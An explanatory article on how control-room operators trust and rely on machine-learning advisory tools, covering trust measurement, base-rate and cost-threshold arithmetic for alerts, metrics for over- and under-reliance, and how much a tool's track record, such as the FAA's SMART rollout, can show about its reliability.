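# Operator Trust in Machine-Learning Advisory Tools in Control Rooms

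## What advisory tools do in control rooms and what trusting them means

In a control room, a few people supervise a large technical system, such as a power grid, a nuclear reactor, a chemical plant or a sector of airspace. These operators watch measurements, work out whether something is going wrong, and act on it. Software has long helped them by displaying data and sounding alarms. Advisory tools go further by using a model fitted to past data to alert, diagnose or recommend, but a human still decides and acts. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, found 81 studies of how operators work with AI-based decision support. The oldest dates from the late 1980s, and 43 appeared between 2015 and 2025.

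An operator can err by following an advisory tool when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. Researchers who study operator trust ask what causes these errors and whether operators' reliance on a tool matches how good it is.

### A shift, and three kinds of advice

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators work at the French transmission company RTE. They keep the flow on each power line within its limits, fit maintenance outages into the day, and prevent congestion that can lead to a blackout. They have dozens of screens, a plan from the day before, and forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. When a line looks likely to overload, they think of remedies largely from experience. They can reconnect lines so that the power takes another route, change a power station's output, draw on a battery, or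 cut consumption by a few percent. They try a remedy in a simulator before carrying it out. Timing matters because switching a line is quick, but starting a generator can take hours.

The job also involves a lot of documentation. In North America, transmission operators must pass a certification exam, and the continental reliability standard runs to 1,926 pages, not counting regional or company procedures (Choi, Jain et al., 2024, *eGridGPT*).

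Advisory tools give operators alerts, diagnoses or recommended actions. An alert draws attention to a condition. One system in the review by Mancuso and colleagues, for example, predicts air traffic reroutes, but the controller still has to find out why traffic must move and what to do about it. A diagnosis names a cause. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses VIPER, a system for US nuclear plants that combines different kinds of plant data with work orders and condition reports to assess the health of equipment. In its test cases, the right answer was sometimes a healthy system and sometimes a specific fault, such as one in a pump's diffuser. A recommended action goes furthest because it proposes a response. A grid tool might propose rearranging the connections at a substation to relieve an overloaded line, and the operator can test that one proposal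 in the simulator instead of searching through many.

Laboratories have recently begun to try language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the same role. In May 2024 Choi and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, presented eGridGPT as the first research effort to apply one to decisions in a grid control room. In their design the software analyses procedures, suggests actions and simulates the results, but a human makes the final decision, partly because the software bears no legal accountability. The preliminary trial covered only the matching of equipment names between the real-time model of the grid and the planning model. By June 2025 Yamani and colleagues, working with Idaho National Laboratory, were proposing a chat interface for VIPER and running experiments on colour-coding its output. They worried that fabricated answers could lead users to wrong conclusions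 about the plant or, if noticed, make them stop trusting the system.

### How a learned tool differs from an alarm

A conventional alarm follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as sounding when the oil in a transformer passes 95 degrees. The alarm may sound too often and its sensor may break, but an operator can learn the rule and predict what the alarm will do. A learned model usually has no such rule for an operator to learn. Its developers fit many parameters to past cases, then count how often the output is right on cases they kept out of the fitting.

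That count gives the tool's reliability, but a single figure can mislead. Suppose a tool is right in 98 percent of cases in calm weather and 70 percent in storms, and one case in ten falls in a storm. Its overall score is about 95 percent, which is too low for calm weather and much too high for storms. If storms rise to three cases in ten, the score drops to about 90 percent even though the model hasn't changed. The kind of error matters too, since a tool may miss very few overloads but still raise many false alerts. A statement of reliability should therefore specify both the kind of case and the kind of error.

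Engineers call such a change distribution shift, in which new cases no longer resemble those the developers used to train or test the model. A mild shift might bring more storms of a familiar kind. In a severe shift, the model receives a kind of case that was never in its data. It may still produce an answer in the same format and with the same apparent precision as before, so nothing on the screen warns the operator. Power grids are especially exposed to distribution shift. Marot and colleagues reported that grid behaviour now changes even within a year because of the move to renewable energy, and that familiar remedies may stop working.

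What operators have learned about a tool may no longer hold after an update. A retrained version can score better overall but do worse on the cases where operators had come to rely on the old one.

The theory of trust in automation developed mostly around machines that were not trained on data, such as autopilots, pump controllers and hazard warnings. Its definitions apply well enough to machine-learning tools, but its findings on how people adjust to a machine's faults need more caution, because a fixed machine tends to keep the same faults long enough for people to learn them.

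### Trust and reliance

The common definition of trust comes from Lee and See's review of the field, *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an operator's behaviour in following a tool's advice, or in leaving something unchecked because the tool is there.

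Some researchers had defined trust differently, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or even as the risky act itself. Lee and See resisted these definitions for a practical reason. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Researchers who define trust as an intention or a behaviour cannot separate its effect from the effects of workload or of the operator's confidence in their own skill.

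*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates reliance on an alerting tool into two parts. Compliance means acting when the tool raises an alert. Reliance on silence means skipping checks because the tool has raised none. Meyer called the second part simply "reliance", but most authors use that word for following a tool in any way, so the longer term is clearer. In a chemical plant with a gas detector, for example, a supervisor who sends someone out at every alert is complying, while one who drops the hourly inspection because the detector has raised no alert is relying on silence. A missed leak will hurt the second supervisor far more than a false alert would.

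People can distrust a tool and follow it anyway. For example, a storm might knock out two power lines and leave a third ten minutes from overloading. A tool recommends a switching operation. The grid operator thinks poorly of the tool, which proposed something useless last week, but finding an alternative by hand would take twenty minutes. The operator therefore runs the proposal through the simulator, sees no new overload, and carries it out. On a questionnaire the next morning, the operator would still give the tool a low rating.

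*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found the same split among students, who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. The paper's explanation is that trust depended on how knowledgeable the source seemed, while reliance depended on social factors that favoured the machine. Lee and See note the opposite case, in which an operator trusts an automatic system and fully intends to use it but does not have time to engage it.

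Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for neglecting it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that designers make false alarms more likely when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, or how often the event occurs. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse from conventional automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

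For advisory tools, the corresponding terms are over-reliance and under-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right. Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong and the operator could have known better. An operator who follows a mistaken diagnosis that every available instrument supports is therefore unlucky rather than over-reliant. One route to over-reliance is automation bias, in which operators use the tool's output in place of their own search for evidence.

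### What good trust would look like

Lee and See group the bases of people's trust in a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does. An air traffic controller who has seen forty conflict alerts this month, thirty-eight of them genuine, can judge the tool by its performance. Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. A nuclear operator may accept a diagnosis because the tool compares pump vibration with temperature, much as an engineer would. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the current use is one they intended. If they built a grid tool to relieve overloaded lines, its purpose gives an operator no reason to trust it with a voltage problem.

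Process is the hardest of these to understand in a learned model, since even its developers may be unable to explain plainly how it reached a given output. Operators can then base their trust only on the model's track record and its designers' stated intentions. This matters if Lee and See are right that trust holds up better when it has several bases rather than one.

Operators can trust a tool before it has a track record, when they have only a training course and a description to go on. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See cite, a written statement of the automation's purpose gave operators high initial faith in it. After that, trust and reliance reinforce each other. People who distrust an automatic pump controller leave it off, so they cannot find out that it has improved. Advisory tools partly avoid this problem because their advice stays on the screen even when an operator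 ignores it. But this helps only if operators later learn whether they or the tool were right, which is often unclear in a control room because an untried remedy produces no result.

Lee and See distinguish calibration, resolution and specificity as aspects of how well trust fits the machine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. A dispatcher who treats a tool's fault locations as near certain when a third are wrong trusts it too much. Discarding the output of an excellent tool shows too little trust.

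Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes good automation from bad. If one forecasting tool on a control desk is excellent and another is barely better than guessing, an operator who rates all the tools "fairly good" has poor resolution, even if that rating fits the average tool.

Trust can be specific in two ways. When functional specificity is high, operators trust some of a tool's functions more than others. A reactor operator, for example, might believe a tool's advice about pumps but doubt its advice about valves. High temporal specificity means that trust changes with the situation, as when a grid operator becomes wary of a tool as a storm arrives and relaxes once it has passed. Temporal specificity may matter most for learned tools because their accuracy can vary so much from one case to the next.

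Calibration compares trust with capability, but the two have no common unit. If an operator scores 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire and the tool is right 85 percent of the time, the theory provides no way to tell whether the operator trusts it too much, too little or the right amount. It is easier to test whether trust rises and falls with the tool's quality, or to skip measuring attitudes and count how often operators followed bad advice and rejected good advice.

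### Measuring trust, and why it parts from behaviour

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021) counts thirty ways of measuring trust. Among questionnaires with a published source, researchers most often use one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury from 2000. It has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and researchers reverse those scores before averaging. Madsen and Gregor wrote their questionnaire, also from 2000, for intelligent decision aids. It has 25 items, five each on perceived understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith.

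The Jian questionnaire has a mixed record. In the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers object that the questionnaire's developers tested single words, then published full statements without reporting how they turned the words into statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable. In its first study, 270 people recruited online each read a short account of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. Trust scores were much higher when the account described good performance, and they predicted whether people said they would use the system. But nobody in that study used any of the systems, so it did not test whether trust scores predict actual use.

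"Trust" scores from different questionnaires may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) pooled data from earlier experiments and found that scores on the Jian questionnaire were only weakly related to those on a version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire that other researchers had adapted to Lee and See's theory. When one experiment finds that a display raises trust and another finds no effect, the results may differ because the experiments used different questionnaires.

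Behavioural measures of trust record what operators do instead of relying on a questionnaire. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which the operator's decision matches the advice. Agreement overstates reliance because a competent operator would often have reached the same decision alone. Careful experiments therefore compare decisions with and without the tool. A more direct measure is checking behaviour, which includes whether the operator opened the raw measurements or ran the simulation before accepting the advice, and how long that took. This measure can also mislead, since an operator in a hurry may skip a check they would have liked to make.

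Stated trust tends to correlate with behaviour, but only loosely. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants' trust in an AI system correlated with their following its advice at 0.425, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation. That figure is doubtful because the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three explanation groups, which is hard to reconcile with a positive one overall. In a 1993 experiment on conventional automation, which Lee and See describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on complacency towards automation and then had them watch for automation failures. Surprisingly, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4 percent of the failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7 percent.

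An operator's trust score may not predict whether they rely on a tool, partly because a questionnaire measures a general impression, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes reliance as a case-by-case decision. Self-confidence is the best-studied of the other factors. In experiments with an automatic controller, people tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the machine, so two operators with identical trust scores could act in opposite ways. Workload, perceived risk and the effort of using the tool also affect the decision.

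Control-room research has relied mainly on what operators say. Mancuso and colleagues closely examined 25 recent studies, 12 of which dealt with trust. Those 12 typically used interviews or questionnaires, with prompts as brief as "Level of trust for the AI suggestion". The reviewers concluded that researchers in this area seldom measure trust rigorously.

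## When a tool's advice should be followed

Judging whether an operator relies on a tool too much or too little requires knowing how much reliance would be right. For alerts, that depends on how often the tool misses real events, how often it raises false alarms, how common the events are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Operators should sometimes act on alerts even when most of them are false, because missing a real event can do much more harm than responding to a false alarm.

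### Why most alerts can be false

A hypothetical tool at a chemical plant monitors pumps for failing seals. It assesses 100,000 situations, and a seal is failing in 500 of them, so the base rate is 0.5 percent. The tool's sensitivity, the share of real events that set off an alert, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of uneventful situations that set off no alert, is 98 percent.

| | Seal failing | Seal sound | Total |
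|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Silence | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 18 percent. When the tool raises no alert, it is wrong in 50 of 97,560 cases, or about 0.05 percent. Its overall accuracy of 98 percent reflects neither figure and is a poor guide anyway, because a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.5 percent accurate.

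Most alerts are false because sound seals vastly outnumber failing ones, and 2 percent of 99,500 is far more than 90 percent of 500. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If seals failed ten times as often, the same tool would raise 4,500 correct alerts and 1,900 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 70 percent. Testing a tool on data where faults are more common than in service can therefore make its alerts look much more dependable than they will be.

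Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds can raise mostly false alerts, because dangerous conditions are usually rare. Operators then often respond slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about warnings in cars. Neither paper dealt with learned models, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector. A machine-learning tool for spotting cardiac arrest in Copenhagen's emergency calls also raised mostly false alerts.

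People find the effect of the base rate hard to see. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example, a mammogram with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians often give the sensitivity when asked for that figure. Counts like those in the table are easier to follow than percentages.

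A learned tool can also pick up a wrong base rate from its training data. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used a tool to sort fictitious patients into colds, influenza and dengue. When the training data contained too many dengue cases, participants were worse at matching their reliance to the tool's correctness. Plant engineers with few real failures on record could create a similar problem by adding extra ones to the training set.

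Making the tool stricter reduces false alerts but causes it to miss more real failures. Signal detection theory models this trade-off by assuming that a detector gives each situation a score. The scores for real events and for uneventful situations form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, called d′, measures how well the detector tells the two apart, and the criterion is the score above which it raises an alert. The seal tool has a d′ of about 3.3. If engineers raise its criterion until only 0.2 percent of sound seals set off an alert, false alerts fall from 1,990 to 199 and the positive predictive value rises to 63 percent, but the tool misses 162 failing seals instead of 50.

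### The cost threshold

To decide whether that trade is worth making, or whether to act on an alert at all, one needs to know the costs. Let C_false be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, such as switching to a standby pump for no reason. Let C_miss be the extra cost of failing to act when the event is real. If the probability of the event is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

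p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless action, the operator should act when the probability of a failure is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. An alert from the seal tool raises the probability of a failing seal to 18 percent, so the operator should act on it, even though more than four alerts in five are false.

Suppose a needless switch does one unit of harm and a missed failure does 20. An operator who ignores every alert misses 500 failures, for 10,000 units of harm. One who acts on every alert makes 1,990 needless switches and misses 50 failures, for 2,990 units. The stricter version of the tool results in about 3,440 units, so the plant is slightly worse off even though the alerts are more believable. An operator who tries to match the tool's record by acting on a random 18 percent of alerts causes about 8,700 units of harm, nearly as much as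 one who ignores the tool.

The right level of compliance is therefore neither 98 percent nor 18 percent. If all alerts look alike and the operator has no other evidence, it is all or nothing, depending on which side of the threshold the alerts fall. The same rule applies to silence, but with a different probability, so compliance and reliance on silence can need opposite levels:

| Cost of a miss, in needless actions | Threshold | After an alert (18%) | After silence (0.05%) |
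|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Do not act on the alert alone | Rely on silence |
| 20 | 4.8% | Act | Rely on silence |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | Act | Do not rely on silence |

The last row might describe a toxic gas leak, where inspection rounds remain worthwhile even with a good detector running.

Researchers in medical decision-making developed the same rule, although doctors have not used it widely. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. A person's threshold also implies how they weigh the two errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent is treating a missed cancer as four times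 as bad as a needless biopsy. By the same logic, an operator who ignores the seal tool's alerts is acting as if a failed seal were less than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless switch. A plant manager may well disagree, and the two should then discuss how bad each outcome is rather than whether to trust the tool.

The rule assumes that the operator must decide now, without further information. Often the operator can check first, and the threshold for checking is lower because checking is usually less disruptive than acting. C_false must also include the attention that a needless action takes from other work. This loss of attention may grow as alerts become more frequent, so a rule that is right for ten alerts a shift could be wrong for two hundred.

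Djulbegovic and colleagues add the condition that the predicted event must be distinct from the harm the action is meant to prevent. Suppose a grid tool predicts the loss of a line, rather than a fault that might lead to it. The remedy costs a twentieth as much as losing the line, and the operator pays for it whether or not the line is lost. If the remedy always worked, it would be worth using when the probability of losing the line was above 5 percent. If it prevents only half of such losses, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

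Finally, the probability has to be accurate. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* states this assumption for medical models, where about x of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of x percent should have the disease. An operator has to get the probability from a confidence display or from experience with the tool, and either can be misleading.

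### Adding the operator's own evidence

Operators usually have evidence of their own. Suppose the seal tool raises an alert and the operator checks a pressure gauge that reads high for 90 percent of failing seals and 10 percent of sound ones, with errors independent of the tool's. Of the 2,440 alerts, 604 will have a high reading, and 405 of those will be real, or 67 percent. The other 1,836 will have a normal reading, and only 45 of those will be real, or about 2.5 percent. That is below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the operator should reject the alerts with a normal reading, which are most of the tool's alerts.

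Switching pumps only when the tool's alert and the gauge agree costs 2,099 units, compared with 2,990 for following the tool alone. Without the tool, a high gauge reading means a failing seal only 4.3 percent of the time. That is just under the threshold for switching pumps, so an operator with only the gauge should never switch. Using both works better than using either alone because the gauge separates the tool's correct alerts from its false ones.

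This benefit can vanish if the same fault can mislead both sources. Suppose the tool and the gauge use the same pressure sensor, and drift in that sensor causes most of the tool's false alerts. The gauge might then read high in 80 percent of false alerts instead of 10 percent. A high reading after an alert would mean a 20 percent chance of a failing seal, and a normal reading would still mean a 10 percent chance. Both are above the threshold, so the operator should act whatever the gauge shows and gains nothing by checking it. Checking may even do harm if the operator takes agreement between the two as independent confirmation. The same can happen without a shared sensor if an operator who has already seen the alert interprets an ambiguous gauge reading to fit it.

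Whether to follow a tool's advice also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If nothing distinguishes a tool's wrong answers from its right ones, the best policy is to follow either the tool or the operator, whichever is right more often. An operator can do better only by recognising situations in which the tool tends to fail, such as just after a pump restarts.

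In practice, people often fail to get the full benefit of working with a tool. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones by the length of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. They then worked with one of two simulated alarm aids, neither of which had learned from data. With the better aid, whose d′ was 2.6, students reached only 2.0, or 2.5 if they were told after each decision whether they were right. With the worse aid, whose d′ was 1.05, they fell to 1.6, below their unaided level. No group did better than the better partner alone.

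In theory, someone who perfectly combined two independent sources with those strengths could reach a d′ of about 3.2, although a plain red or green cue conveys less information than the calculation assumes. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate, relying partly on it and partly on their own judgment, however good it was. They recommend pairing a person with an aid only when the two use different information or different methods, and otherwise giving the task to whichever performs it better.

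### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The agreement rate, which researchers often use first to count reliance errors, does not distinguish good reliance from bad. If a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, one operator might accept its advice in exactly those 80, while another accepts all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Both agree with the tool 80 percent of the time, but the second has over-relied 20 times and under-relied 20 times.

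Schemmer and colleagues instead ask people to judge each case first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, since when the two match there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the tool. Suppose an operator disagrees with a tool about 50 possible faults:

| First judgement | Advice | What the operator does | Outcome | Cases |
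|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the tool | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Does not switch | Under-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Does not switch | Correct self-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 5 |

These counts give two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that the operator corrected after receiving correct advice, here 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that the operator kept despite wrong advice, here 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. This operator's main problem is under-reliance. A simpler measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. It would be 34 percent here, but it doesn't show which switches were mistakes.

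In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30 percent and relative self-reliance was 72 percent. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 39 percent, a difference that only just reached statistical significance, and relative self-reliance hardly changed. The highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without affecting over-reliance.

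*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but this combined score does not show how participants handled wrong advice. They overrode it in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

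Asking people for their own judgement before showing them a tool's advice can change how they respond to it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out. Some saw the advice at once, while others used a two-step method in which they decided first and then saw the advice. Those who decided first accepted more wrong advice, although an earlier experiment by other researchers had found the opposite. Control-room tools commonly show their advice at once, so results from the two-step method may not apply to them. Researchers have also rarely tried the method on experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Most used the two-step method, and 20 of the 22 relied on novices.

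Counting by outcomes has a deeper problem. An operator who acts on all the seal tool's alerts will follow 1,990 false ones, and the count can record each as over-reliance even though every decision was right given what the operator knew. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets out to fix this.

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows the probabilities. They define reliance as the probability of following the tool when it and the person disagree, and the appropriate level of reliance as that of the ideal decision-maker. They then split any shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

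Suppose an operator and a tool disagree in 100 cases, half in calm weather and half in storms, and exactly one of them is right each time. The tool is right in 45 of the calm cases but only 15 of the storm cases. Always following it gives 60 correct decisions, the best anyone can do without considering the weather. The ideal is to follow it in calm weather and ignore it in storms, which gives 80. An operator who follows the tool in a random half of cases relies on it at the ideal rate but makes only about 50 correct decisions. An operator who follows it in every calm case and 30 random storm cases over-relies on it, at 80 percent instead of 50, but makes about 68 correct decisions.

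Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the advice more often than the ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. Training them to trust the tool less would have barely improved their performance, whereas helping them recognise its weaknesses might have improved it a lot. The reanalysis also found a flaw in an earlier hotel-review experiment. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using their judgments as well, so the experiment could hardly show people and AI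 doing better together.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right target

One objection to trust calibration is that it confuses an attitude with a behaviour. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on mostly conventional automation in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* and recommended studying behaviour directly, because the same level of trust can lead to different behaviours. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the correlation between trust scores and agreement was only 0.25.

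The cost threshold shows why trust and reliance should sometimes differ. Suppose 18 percent of the seal tool's alerts are correct and the operator knows this, so the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated. The operator should still act on every alert if a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless switch, but should ignore them all if a miss costs only four times as much. To decide, the operator needs both a sound estimate of the probability that an alert is correct, which calibrated trust provides, and the threshold to compare it with.

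Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the broader objection that trust calibration presupposes that someone can say which advice was correct, and that the goals and options are already settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter, and the hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips and is injured. Knowing that the tool was trustworthy about distance is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well. Following a tool is, for Benk and Sokol, only one way of handling uncertainty, and perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone. They accept that trust calibration suits well-defined problems, but argue that researchers have extended it to medicine, law and finance without checking whether its assumptions hold there.

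One response to a vague standard for following advice is to define it better, as Guo and colleagues do. Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only once someone has specified the decision problem, including the value of each outcome.

For control-room alerts, the reply is the stronger argument. An inspection can usually establish whether a seal is failing, and a plant can make a rough estimate of the cost of ignoring a correct alert or acting on a false one. The objection is stronger for recommended actions. When a grid tool recommends opening a line during a storm, several other remedies may work too, and nobody will observe what they would have done. The operator may also have good reason to wait ten minutes for a new forecast or to call the neighbouring control room first. An experiment that scores only acceptance and rejection would count that operator as under-relying on the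 tool.

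## What a track record can show about reliability

To use the cost threshold, an operator needs to know roughly how often the tool is right, which can be estimated from its past performance. This works well for common cases whose outcomes are known quickly. A tool that forecasts electricity demand every five minutes produces 2,016 forecasts a week to compare with actual demand. Emergencies are much rarer, so the record has the least evidence about the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

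### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tool has made 300 recommendations and all of them were right. It may be perfect, but a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 300 independent cases, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Statisticians call 1 percent the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate, because a tool with any higher error rate would produce an error-free record less than one time in twenty.

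For n independent cases without an error, the limit is the error rate p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure, for samples of more than 30 patients. If a critical situation comes up once a week in a control room, the rule gives:

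| Faultless cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 months |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 cases, or 91 years.

Assessors need fewer cases if they have other evidence, such as tests during development. One way to combine the two is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident, before a tool enters service, that it errs in no more than 1 case in 10,000. The worst assumption about the other 10 percent is that the error rate is just above 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest to detect. About 830 faultless cases would then justify 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below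 1 in 1,000, reducing the time needed from 58 years to 16. But if the engineers are only 50 percent confident at the start, they need about 3,270 cases, so the method saves no time.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard starting assumptions, such as treating all failure rates as equally likely, can make reliability estimates dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. Ninety percent confidence is harder to defend for a learned model than for an alarm whose rule an engineer can read.

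### Why real records are weaker

Most cases in a record are routine. Suppose a grid tool has made 3,000 recommendations without an error:

| Situation | Cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm weather | 2,760 | 0.1% |
| Storm, one line lost | 210 | 1.4% |
| Storm, several lines lost | 30 | 10% |

The overall limit of 0.1 percent mostly reflects the tool's performance in calm weather. Even the 10 percent limit for the worst cases may be too low, because the rule of three assumes that cases are independent. If all 30 of the worst cases came from two storms, they are closer to two independent tests than to 30.

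Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much confidence in software a failure-free record can justify in the worst case when assessors doubt that cases are independent. As the record grew longer, that confidence first rose, then fell, and eventually approached zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

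Acting on a warning can also make it impossible to tell whether the warning was correct. If a tool warns of an overload and the operator reroutes the power, nobody finds out whether the line would have overloaded. Suppose the tool raises 100 such warnings in a year. Operators act on 80, and none of those lines overload. They dismiss the other 20, and two of those lines overload. The share of correct warnings could be anything from 2 percent, if none of the 80 lines would have overloaded, to 82 percent, if all of them would have. The rate among the dismissed warnings, two in 20, isn't a reliable estimate for the other 80 because operators probably dismissed the warnings that looked weakest.

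Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model. Some control-room cases are easier to check, such as when an engineer can open a pump and look at the seal.

Many recommendations are never scored. On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put SMART into use around Washington, D.C. The system uses AI to predict air traffic flows and, according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, identify potential conflicts before flights depart. Specialists forward its scheduling recommendations, and managers at each air traffic facility decide whether to adopt them. Ryan reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) that by 10 November the system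 had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each, and that the FAA was extending it to all 22 of the country's en route centres.

Those 180 flights are weak evidence of reliability. Even if they were independent recommendations, all judged correct, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.7 percent. But the 180 are rerouted flights, so they exclude recommendations that managers rejected, and the minutes saved are relative to routes that nobody flew. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers had asked how the FAA tracks accepted and overridden recommendations, how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and what would count as success in a planned 90-day evaluation. The national expansion came after 50 days. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive proof of proper validation,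 according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). The stakes are lower than in some control rooms because controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

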